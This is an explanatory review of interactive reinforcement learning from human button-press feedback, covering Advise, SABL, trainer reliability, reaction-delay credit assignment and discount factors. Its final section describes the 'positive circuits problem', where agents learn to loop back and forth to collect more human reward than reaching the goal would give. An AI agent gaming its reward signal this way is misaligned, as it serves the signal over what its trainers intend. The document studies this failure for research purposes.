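TAMER and COACH both use the size of the trainer's signal. TAMER learns to predict it, and COACH uses it to set the size of a correction. Griffith and colleagues use only the signal's sign, treating each press as a vote of "right" or "wrong" on the action the agent has just taken. As with COACH, weak praise can't count against an action. They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that noise sometimes flips a vote.

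### How Advise counts votes

Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the trainer: the consistency C, which is the probability that a vote is correct. Suppose an action has an even chance of being optimal before anyone votes. If it is optimal, each vote on it is positive with probability C. If it isn't, each vote is positive with probability 1 − C. By Bayes' rule, a positive vote multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), and a negative vote divides them by the same amount. Only the number of positive votes minus the number of negative votes, D, matters in the end:

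P(optimal) = Cᴰ / [Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ]

With C = 0.8 and D = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Twelve positive votes and ten negative ones give the same answer as two positive votes alone.

This formula treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues assumed in their experiments that each state has only one optimal action, so a vote for one action also counts against the others. If one of four actions has D = 2 and nobody has voted on the other three, its probability is 0.84. This is lower than the formula's 0.94 because each of the four actions started at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

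An Advise agent also learns from a task reward, using a form of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. The agent combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, from the task reward alone, the agent gives the approved action a 10 per cent chance of being the best and the other three 30 per cent each. After the two votes, it takes the approved action 64 per cent of the time.

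If the designer sets C to 0.99 for the same trainer, that figure rises to 99.9 per cent, and the agent's own experience hardly matters. But a trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time will approve a wrong action twice in a row about once in 25 times. The agent would then repeat the mistake until later votes or a lot of experience corrected it.

### Tests with simulated and human trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The trainer was a program that looked up the optimal action, which a person had labelled in advance for every state.

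They compared Advise with three methods that turn votes into numbers. *Reward Shaping* adds the numbers to the task reward. *Action Biasing* adds them to the action values, but only when the agent chooses an action. *Control Sharing* sometimes lets the agent take the action with the best feedback instead of the one it would have chosen. The table gives each method's gain in total reward over an agent with no trainer, across 300 games, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The "imperfect" trainer voted on half of the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time.

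| Method | Pac-Man, perfect trainer | Frogger, perfect trainer | Pac-Man, imperfect trainer | Frogger, imperfect trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise did best in three of the four cases. It had the advantage of being given the true value of C, and the simulated trainer made random, independent errors, as the formula assumes. The other methods have several settings, which the researchers tuned for the perfect trainer and then kept fixed. This handicap partly reflects a real drawback of those methods, because their settings depend on the game as well as on the trainer. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the other three methods had almost no effect with their old settings, while Advise still helped.

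The researchers also tested Advise with incorrect values of C. With C set to 0.55 for a trainer whose true value was 0.8, the agent learned little faster than it would have alone, because a vote carries no information when C is 0.5. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning. The trainer voted on half of all actions, so later votes probably corrected most mistakes. Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can lead to a worse policy when votes are rare, and recommend erring only slightly upwards.

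In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), people trained agents better than a simulated trainer did. The 26 volunteers voted on videos of Pac-Man that paused after each move, and the agents learned from the recorded votes afterwards. With C set to 0.7, these agents averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 for agents trained on the simulated trainer's votes and 426 and 354 for agents trained without votes. The simulated trainer was based on only one winning strategy and voted against good moves from others, whereas people could approve of several strategies. Assuming one correct action per state therefore seems to have hurt the simulated trainer's agents more than people's mistakes hurt theirs.

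### When silence is a vote

Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers stayed silent after 30 per cent of moves on average, and Advise ignores silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from silence if it knows the trainer's habits. They built an algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), to do this.

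SABL uses three probabilities to model a trainer. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If the trainer thinks the action was right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise reward it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it.

Take two trainers who each misjudge 5 per cent of actions. Anna rewards nine out of ten actions that she thinks are right, but punishes only one in ten that she thinks are wrong (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9). Ben does the reverse. The chance that Anna stays silent after a right action is

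0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

and after a wrong action it is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

For Ben, these two figures are reversed. If an action had an even chance of being right, Anna's silence lowers that chance to 14 per cent and Ben's raises it to 86 per cent. If a trainer is equally likely to be silent after a right action and a wrong one, silence leaves the chance unchanged.

An explicit press from either trainer multiplies or divides the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, as in Advise with C = 0.95. But SABL uses no task reward, so it depends entirely on the trainer.

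### Four types of trainer

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the agent's correct actions and more than half of its incorrect ones. Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteers included students and members of online dog-training groups. The researchers also paid people on Mechanical Turk, with a bonus if the agent learned well. Some of these paid workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of the dog.

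| Strategy | Responds to right actions | Responds to wrong actions | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually | Seldom | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Seldom | Usually | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Seldom | Seldom | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Reward-focused training is common among dog trainers, and in the first volunteer study people with more experience training dogs were significantly more likely to use it. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. Among paid workers without a special background, silence was usually rare, so an agent had less to gain from interpreting it.

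People also made few mistakes. About 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' presses were wrong, and 3.4 per cent in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. But it is easy to see which way a dog should run, so these rates might not hold in a harder task.

There is also no safe default way to interpret silence. Cederborg and colleagues found that their Pac-Man agents did better when the program counted silence as approval, even if the experimenters had told people that it would count as disapproval. Counting silence as approval would be wrong for a reward-focused dog trainer. The Pac-Man result may also be partly due to the videos, which showed much better play than random moves. Even without anyone's votes, an agent that counted every move in the videos as approved did better than one that counted every move as disapproved.

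### Learning the trainer's habits

A designer seldom knows a trainer's habits in advance, so Loftin and colleagues built a second version, I-SABL ("inferring" SABL), to estimate them during training. It uses *expectation maximisation*, a method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other:

1. The program starts with a guess at the policy the trainer wants.
2. It works out how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the feedback so far if that guess were right.
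3. It uses these results to choose a weight for silence, positive if silence has mostly followed right actions and negative if it has mostly followed wrong ones.
4. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest score, adding up the positive votes, negative votes and silences with their weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose explicit votes have already shown that the dog should run left when a rat comes from the left. If the trainer usually rewards this and says nothing when the dog runs elsewhere, the program can infer that silence means "wrong" and interpret silence the same way when rats come from other directions.

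In the first volunteer study, 71 of the 126 participants finished training at least one dog. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with simplified versions of TAMER and Cobot's algorithm, which averaged the rewards for each action. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53 per cent of the SABL sessions, compared with 17 per cent for the TAMER-like version and 19 per cent for the Cobot-like one. SABL was set to ignore silence, so its lead can't have come from how it interpreted silence. It may have come from treating presses as votes for or against an action, but SABL also counted only the last press after each action, which let people correct a slip. The other two algorithms added up all the presses.

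The second study tested the value of interpreting silence. Of 43 people, many of them experienced dog trainers, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50 per cent of sessions, while SABL, which again ignored silence, did so in 23 per cent. This is good evidence that inferring a trainer's habits helps with reward-focused trainers, but the gain might not be as large with the Mechanical Turk workers.

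The user studies measured how many actions the agents needed, and the clearest figures for the number of button presses come from simulated trainers. In a 15-by-15 grid, the agent had to work out which of 192 policies the trainer had in mind. Each policy was the best route to one of 48 goals under one of four rules about obstacles, so feedback on one step was evidence about the whole route.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL: steps | I-SABL: presses | SABL ignoring silence: steps | SABL ignoring silence: presses |
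|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 39 | 47 | 41 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 54 | 153 | 71 |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 15 | 191 | 37 |

Inferring the trainer's habits cut the number of presses by 60 per cent with the punishment-focused trainer. With the reward-focused trainer, it more than halved the number of steps, but the reduction in presses was small enough to be due to chance. When SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's real habit, in most runs it failed to find the policy.

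Both versions assume that a trainer's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer study, however, 15 per cent of sessions changed type between the first half and the second, most often from reward-focused to balanced. If a trainer stops after a dozen rewards, as with the frog beside the water, a SABL agent set up for Anna's habits would treat every later silence as evidence that the action was probably wrong. After 20 silent steps, it would give stepping forward a lower probability of being correct than it did before the first reward. I-SABL might revise its estimate of the trainer in time, but it cannot represent a habit that changed halfway through.

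### What votes leave out

Advise and SABL treat human reward as a vote on whether an action is right or wrong, not as a measure of how wrong it is. A short detour and a walk into the ghost therefore both count as simply wrong. An Advise agent can still learn the difference from the task reward, but a SABL agent can't.

Votes also don't reflect how an action compares with the agent's usual behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes COACH from Advise and SABL on this point. If trainers praise a mediocre action early and punish it later, as the experiment with three virtual dogs suggests they may, the early and late votes cancel, and the program treats a deliberate change of standard as random error. A reviewer of the Advise paper for the NeurIPS conference raised the same problem with shaping, where a trainer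 teaching a rat to pull a chain soon stops rewarding it for merely approaching the chain. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early votes would guide the agent's exploration, and that what it learned from the task reward would produce the right behaviour once the votes stopped. This is a reasonable answer for Advise, but it means relying on the task reward, not the trainer alone, to teach the final behaviour.

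Loftin and colleagues defend votes by arguing that a bigger signal may not mean a better action. The trainer might be expressing frustration, or judging the agent's performance as a whole. One of their volunteers described giving increasing amounts of reward, up to five presses for a correct move, whereas COACH's theory predicts that praise will shrink as the agent learns. *Learning Something from Nothing* adds that if a trainer can say "ok" or "good", a designer has no principled way to decide whether to count these as +1 and +3 or as +1 and +17.

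The rat-chasing game did not test these arguments, because it offered only one size of reward and punishment. Research on other kinds of feedback is mixed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes numerical scores as much more expressive than comparisons, but poorly calibrated and less consistent between people. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a robot learned people's preferences better when they could show on a scale how strongly they preferred one option. Metz and colleagues list work by Yu and others in which scores worked better than binary feedback once the method accounted for who gave them. The size of feedback therefore carries information, but an agent may need to account for who the trainer is to use it. Loftin and colleagues suggest that their model could include size by counting repeated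 button presses as a more certain vote, because a person is less likely to press a button three times by mistake than once.

### Estimating how reliable a trainer is

Advise needs a value for C before training starts, and small differences in the adviser's accuracy can greatly affect how well the agent learns. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), simulated advisers who were right 80 per cent of the time made little difference to the learner's performance. With advisers who were right 95 per cent of the time, the learner did nearly as well as with perfect advice.

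*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extends Advise to several trainers and estimates C for each of them during training, again by expectation maximisation. The agent checks the votes against its current belief about the right action, which comes partly from the task reward. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that an action is right, and a trainer has given that action three positive votes and one negative. Three votes are correct if the action is right and one is correct if it isn't, so the new estimate is

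C = (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7

The program then updates its belief about the action using the new C, repeats the calculation, and averages the results over the state-action pairs it visits.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, tested this approach in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20 to 90 per cent. The estimates settled at the true values, and the agent learned faster than with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. A trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent of the time, because the program learned to reverse that trainer's feedback, which would have misled the agent if C had been fixed at 0.8.

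This depends on having a task reward. If a state has only two actions, the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish a trainer who is usually right from one who is usually wrong and prefers the other action. The method also gives each trainer a single figure for the whole task, which would not reflect a difference between good judgment in open space and bad judgment near the ghost.

Some feedback that seems unreliable may only be late. The NeurIPS reviewer also commented that much inconsistency could come from people who respond only after the agent has taken another action, and one of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers complained that "my timing was off". Advise and SABL both apply a vote to the agent's most recent action, so a correct judgement that arrives one action late can become a wrong vote.

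## Which action did the trainer mean? Reaction delay and credit assignment

A late button press is a problem whether the program treats it as a reward, a label, a verdict or a vote, because the program still has to match the press to an action. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They didn't study where the limit lies.

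### How long a judgement takes

Knox and Stone assume that a human takes at least 0.2 seconds to respond, which is consistent with experiments the psychologist William Hockley published in 1984. Hockley measured how long people took to respond when searching for an item on a display or in memory. Most response times were close together, with a long tail of slow ones.

When people had more items to search on a display, even their fastest responses came later. When they had more items to search in memory, their fastest responses took about the same time, but the slow tail of the distribution grew longer. Correcting for delay with a single number can account for a shift in the whole distribution of response times, but not for a longer tail.

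*A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) gives Hockley's average response times as 540 to 1,094 milliseconds. Even a simple search therefore took more than twice the minimum, and a trainer also has to decide whether the agent's action was good. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay of live feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. *GUIDE*, in which the trainer gives a continuous score with the mouse, found longer delays in its own games. Scores matched the intended moments best when they were shifted back by 1 second in two maze games and by 2 seconds in a bowling game. Some of those 2 seconds probably aren't reaction time, because the trainer may have to wait to see where the ball is going. The program has to allow for this wait too, but a laboratory test of reaction time wouldn't measure it.

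People can also respond too early. Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, recorded people teaching a robotic dinosaur that was choosing toy buildings to knock down. The teachers didn't wait for it to finish an action before speaking. The researchers distinguish direction, given before an action; guidance, given while the robot is showing what it intends to do; and feedback, given after the action is complete. Sophie's trainers similarly used rewards to give direction. None of the methods below allows for this, because they all assign a signal to past behavior.

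### Spreading credit with a delay distribution

For fast tasks, TAMER's designer chooses a *delay distribution*, a probability density f(x) over the number of seconds x between an action and the trainer's response. If an action began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, its credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. The credits for all past actions add up to 1, and the program drops actions too old to have a realistic chance of being the target.

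In Mountain Car, each action lasts about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone modeled the trainer's reaction delay with a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so every delay in this range is equally likely. Suppose a press arrives just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds before the press, which is less than the minimum delay, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press, and 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second window, so its credit is 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25.

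Knox and Stone also illustrate their method with a skewed curve, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28. If this curve starts at 0.2 seconds, to respect the minimum, it peaks at 0.48 seconds and has an average of 0.76. The table compares the credits from the two distributions:

| Action | Seconds before the press | Credit, uniform | Credit, gamma (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
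| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| All before that | More than 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 |

Both distributions are plausible, but the gamma curve assigns more than half of the credit to actions that the uniform window ignores. If the trainers' delays followed the gamma curve, the uniform window used in the experiment would have excluded the intended action more often than not. Knox and Stone don't report measuring their trainers' delays, so we can't tell which distribution was closer. Such a mistake might not have mattered much in this task, because the car often has to accelerate in the same direction for many steps in a row.

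### One update or many

Once the program has calculated the credits, TAMER's linear model makes a single update. It multiplies the features of each recent action by that action's credit and adds the results to get a sort of blended action. It then compares its prediction for the blend with the trainer's signal, h, and adjusts its weights. Because the model is linear, its prediction for the blend equals the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the separate actions.

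Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, make each action a separate training example with the full signal as its label. The credit, w, only determines how much each example counts. The program tries to minimise

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

for every recent state-action pair.

Suppose two actions have a credit of 0.5 each. The model predicts a reward of 2 for one of them and 0 for the other, and the trainer presses +1. The average prediction is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, which matches the press, so TAMER's single update changes nothing. Deep TAMER computes an error for each action, so it lowers the prediction of 2 and raises the prediction of 0, moving both towards 1.

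Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at one action, and they spread the credit only because they don't know which. Their update lets the model attribute a press mostly to one action. But it would also have changed nothing if the two predictions had been swapped, so the model can keep crediting the wrong action until a press doesn't fit its predictions. Deep TAMER's separate examples make sense if the trainer is judging every action in the window, but if the press was meant for only one, the others get a wrong label. Later presses can correct this when those actions occur alongside different ones. Until then, each prediction is an average of the feedback the trainer gave shortly after the action.

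The length of the window makes this more serious. Warnell and colleagues used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 frames per second, this covers 76 frames, so a single press becomes 76 examples with the same label and an equal weight of about 0.013. The program also stores these examples and trains on them again later. The shared label should do little harm if the agent was doing much the same thing for those 3.8 seconds, but it fits poorly if the agent made both a good move and a bad one.

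*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a third option, in which the program multiplies the signal by each action's credit to get that action's label. A press of +1 in the Mountain Car example would label the three credited actions 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If the trainer presses several times, the program adds the results. Knox and Stone (2014) likewise describe each signal as contributing to the labels of several recent actions. This method suits trainers who press repeatedly to show stronger approval. It also makes the labels smaller when the agent acts faster, since each press is split among more actions. In a 76-frame window, one press would contribute only 0.013 to each label. Smaller labels aren't a problem in themselves, because a TAMER agent only needs to rank the actions correctly.

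### A fixed lag and a fading trace

COACH uses a fixed lag instead of a delay distribution. When a signal arrives, the program skips back a set number of steps and starts assigning credit from there. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues set this lag to six steps of 33 milliseconds, or 0.198 seconds, almost exactly Knox and Stone's minimum response time.

An *eligibility trace* covers slower responses. The trace, e, is a running record of how to change the policy to make recent actions more likely. At every step the program shrinks the old record by a decay rate λ and adds the action from six steps ago:

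e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

When the trainer sends a signal h, the program changes the policy by α × h × e, where α is the learning rate and e is a decaying trace of recent actions. One press therefore affects many actions, and older actions count for less.

MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for presses of +1 and −1, and λ = 0.9999 for presses of +4. An action's weight halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, which is 13.5 steps (about 0.45 seconds) for λ = 0.95 and 6,931 steps (about 3.8 minutes) for λ = 0.9999.

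With the faster decay, an action from 0.2 seconds before the press has a weight of 1, one from 0.65 seconds before has a weight of about 0.5, and one from 1.1 seconds before has about 0.25. The trainer could therefore have been responding to the action with the largest weight only if they reacted as fast as a person can. A trace always gives less credit to older actions, so it can't match a distribution of reaction delays that starts at 0.2 seconds and peaks later. About 39 per cent of the total weight also goes to actions more than 0.8 seconds old, outside the range that MacGlashan and colleagues give for human delay. This may not have mattered much for the TurtleBot, because a robot that drives forward for a second takes the same action 30 times in a row, and all 30 should get the same credit.

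The slower decay keeps actions eligible for credit far longer than reaction time would require. The trainer taught each behaviour in less than two minutes, and after two minutes an action still has about 70 per cent of its original weight. The published algorithm never resets the trace, so a press of +4 credits nearly everything the robot has done since training began, including its early mistakes. This probably worked for luring because the robot spent much of the session following the ball correctly.

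### Different settings for similar tasks

Deep COACH also combines a lag with a trace, but Arumugam and colleagues give conflicting lengths for the lag. They set it to one step, which they describe as "just over 1s", but they say in a footnote that they slowed Minecraft to 250 milliseconds per tick. That gave four actions per second, so one step would last a quarter of a second. Their training times fit the longer figure better. In one task the agent took 500 steps, which would last about two minutes at four per second, but they report 10 to 15 minutes of training, though some of that time may have been pauses.

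The uncertainty affects how far back in time each press applies. Deep COACH's decay rate is 0.35, so an action's weight halves after 0.66 steps, or 0.17 seconds with the short step and about 0.7 seconds with the long one. The program stores up to ten steps for each press, but the latest three have about 96 per cent of the weight.

GUIDE uses only a constant lag. It argues that this is reasonable when the trainer gives a score continuously, because the program no longer has to work out which actions an occasional press refers to. This is partly convincing. If the score falls sharply, the program can look for the cause a fixed time earlier, and it receives a new score straight afterwards. But the trainer still needs longer for some judgements than for others, and moving the mouse takes time. GUIDE also says it used the same lag in all its studies, although it reports 2 seconds for bowling and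 1 second for the maze games.

| System and task | Credit starts | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | 0.2 s before the signal | 0.6 s |
| TAMER, TurtleBot | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| COACH, TurtleBot | 0.2 s | Halves every 0.45 s, or every 3.8 min for +4 |
| Deep TAMER, bowling | 0.2 s | 4 s |
| Deep TAMER, Minecraft | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Deep COACH, Minecraft | One step (0.25 s or just over 1 s) | Falls by 65% per step |
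| GUIDE, bowling | 2 s | Only that moment |
| GUIDE, maze games | 1 s | Only that moment |
| Deep TAMER, maze games | 0.2 s | 1 s |

For bowling, GUIDE and Deep TAMER roughly agree on the average delay. Deep TAMER's window is centered at 2.1 seconds, close to GUIDE's 2, although Deep TAMER spreads the credit over nearly 4 seconds. They disagree about the maze games. There, GUIDE tested a version of Deep TAMER with a window of 0.2 to 1 second, but GUIDE's own trials suggested a delay of 1 second. If that delay was typical, about half of the trainers' responses would have come too late for the window. This may have put Deep TAMER at a disadvantage, so the comparison isn't purely a test of how each method interprets feedback.

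A window that is too long can cause a different problem. Arumugam and colleagues saw their Deep TAMER agent get stuck turning one way and then the other, and blamed overlapping windows. Suppose the trainer punishes a left turn and, one second later, rewards a right turn. Each press applies to a 1.8-second window, so the two windows overlap by 0.8 seconds, and everything the agent did in that overlap gets both a negative and a positive label. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't try a shorter window to see whether the looping stopped. They chose their settings by "prolonged but informal tuning".

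*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that designers most often use a setting for how many past steps a signal applies to, and usually find its value in practice, apparently by trial and error.

### Slowing the agent down

A designer can avoid much of this by giving the trainer more time. Some programs pause after every action until the trainer has had a chance to respond, and Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed. But Knox and Stone point out that slowing a simulation may change the character of the task, and that slowing a physical task, such as flying a helicopter, may not be possible.

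Peng and colleagues built an agent that slows down only when it is unsure what to do. Its task was to carry out commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room" in a simulated home, and it learned from reward and punishment using SABL. To measure how unsure the agent is, the program calculates the *entropy* of its beliefs about which action is best:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability that a given action is the best one, and H is 0 when the agent is certain. (In this formula, H has nothing to do with TAMER's reward function.) The program then sets the time per step, T, in seconds:

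T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

If the agent gives one action a 95 per cent chance of being best and another 5 per cent, H is about 0.2 and the step takes 0.57 seconds. If two actions are equally likely to be best, H is 0.69 and the step takes 1.81 seconds.

Sixty people on Mechanical Turk each trained two agents. Some agents always took 0.5 seconds per step, some always took 2 seconds, and the rest adapted their speed. Without instructions about the changing speed, the results were:

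- The adaptive agent needed significantly fewer actions than the fast one, with no significant difference in total training time.
- It needed significantly less time than the slow agent, with no significant difference in the number of actions.
- The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly between the three.

People also gave feedback on a larger share of the adaptive agent's slow steps than of its fast ones. The extra time may explain this, but the agent slowed down when it was unsure, so it may also have made more mistakes for trainers to correct on those steps. In a preliminary study where agents moved at constant speeds, slower agents also received more feedback, which supports the first explanation. One participant described feeling "less stressful when the dog slows down".

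Slowing the agent down should also help with credit assignment. Peng and colleagues chose 0.5 seconds per step as the fastest speed partly because they thought it gave trainers enough time, but all of Hockley's average response times are longer than that. At that speed, a typical response would arrive one or two actions late. At 2 seconds per step, it would usually arrive before the next action began. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the benefit of more time to think, since both come from the same change in speed.

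Of the trainers who expressed a preference between the variable-speed and constant-speed agents, 73 per cent chose the constant-speed agent, generally because they found it easier to predict or control.

### Does correcting for delay make a difference?

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of delay with a simulated trainer in an eight-by-eight maze. The trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, and the agent also received a task reward. In some runs, the feedback arrived immediately. In others, it arrived after 0, 1 or 2 steps, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

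When the feedback was immediate, an agent that added it to the task reward did better than one that learned from the task reward alone. This advantage disappeared when the feedback was delayed. The agent still treated each piece of feedback as a response to its latest action, which was correct only 30 per cent of the time.

Arakawa and colleagues' own agent, DQN-TAMER, handled the delay better. It learned one model from the task reward and another from human feedback, and spread each feedback signal over recent actions. It outperformed the other agents even though it wrongly assumed that delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps were equally likely. This is encouraging but not a hard test of robustness, because the assumed delays covered exactly the right range and averaged 1 step, compared with a true average of 0.8. A real designer might be wrong by a second or more. DQN-TAMER also combined the two kinds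 of reward differently from the simpler agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from correcting for delay.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, warns that performance can suffer greatly if the assumed distribution of delays doesn't match the trainer's real ones. It also says it is unclear which credit assignment method works best, or how crucial it is to solve the problem at all. Both can be true. A large timing error can ruin training, but a trainer who sees the agent learn the wrong thing from a button press can press again, and in many tasks the agent repeats the same action for longer than a person takes to react.

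Trainers' reaction times differ, which is another reason to doubt a single delay setting. Before training, GUIDE's 50 participants took a reflex test in which they clicked as soon as a screen changed colour. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in Hide-and-Seek, the faster-changing of the two maze games. The researchers suggest that these people's scores matched the agent's actions more closely. The program shifted everyone's scores by the same 1 second, so if someone took 1.5 seconds to respond, it attached their scores to moments half a second too late. But people with quick reflexes may also be better at judging a fast game, and the researchers didn't repeat the training with a separate delay for each person.

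The 2021 survey of interactive reinforcement learning recommends adapting the delay to the user's level of knowledge. A program could estimate the delay from the button presses, much as I-SABL estimates what a trainer's silence means. It would try several delays and keep the one for which the same action in the same situation most often got the same response. This would be difficult early in training, when there are few presses to compare, and a trainer who changed their standards could look like one with an irregular delay. Another option is to ask the trainer. A robot learns less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, and in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the supervisor estimates afterwards how late each takeover was. Asking this about hundreds of button presses would be impractical, but a trainer might be able to answer for a small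 sample.

A decisive test would start by measuring the delays. Trainers would watch a scripted agent make obvious mistakes several seconds apart, so that each press could refer to only one mistake. The experimenters could then estimate each person's delay distribution, and repeat the measurement with subtler mistakes and after half an hour of training, when people might be slower.

The same trainers would then teach real agents that differed only in how they handled delay. One would credit the latest action, another would assume the same fixed lag for every trainer, a third would use the average delay distribution from the first stage, and a fourth the trainer's own distribution. Each version would run at several speeds, on a task where the right action changes often. The training would have to be live, because recorded presses can't show whether a trainer would notice a misplaced reward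 and correct it. If the trainer's own distribution gave better results as the agent got faster, it would be worth measuring every trainer's delays before a session. If crediting the latest action worked just as well even at several actions per second, designers could stop tuning the window.

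## Should an agent plan ahead on human reward?

After a program matches a button press to an action, the discount factor determines how much later presses also count towards that action. TAMER uses a discount factor of 0, so they don't count. Standard reinforcement learning adds them up, usually with a discount factor of at least 0.9.

If an agent that plans ahead learns from a few rewards that the trainer wants it to reach the water, it can find its own way there, perhaps by a better route than the trainer knows. With TAMER, the trainer has to supervise every kind of step.

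Designers had nevertheless tended to use short horizons for human reward. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier systems, partly by writing to the researchers, and found 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie. Pilarski's prosthetic arm used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its full value. Nobody had previously pointed out this pattern or tested whether it was necessary.

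### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose an agent in a corridor is one step from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal, including the last one, which ends the episode, and −p for every step back. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent finishes, it collects 1. If it steps back and forth forever, it collects

−p + 0.9 − 0.81p + 0.729 − … = (0.9 − p) / 0.19

This is more than 1 whenever p is below 0.71. With p = 0.5, the loop is worth 2.1, so the agent stays away from the goal even though the trainer punishes every retreat. From one cell further back, the loop is worth 2.9, compared with 1.9 for going straight to the goal.

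The trainer could punish retreats more or offer a bigger reward at the goal, but both remedies get harder as the discount factor rises:

| Discount factor | Punishment per step back that stops the loop | Goal reward that stops it if a step back costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | None needed |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No amount is enough |

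Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called this the *positive circuits problem*. Researchers already knew that badly written reward functions could contain such loops, but Knox and Stone argued that human reward usually would, because people give more praise than blame. Sophie's trainers did, and so did 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

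### What happened as the discount factor rose

To test this in Mountain Car, Knox and Stone reused the reward models that TAMER had learned from 19 people. They trained a standard learning algorithm on each model's predictions for 4,000 episodes, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. By the end of training with a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit, whichever model it used. With 0.99, this happened for 18 of the 19 models.

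The algorithm worked as intended, since for every model it collected more predicted human reward per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that ignored future reward, and they might have rewarded a planning agent differently.

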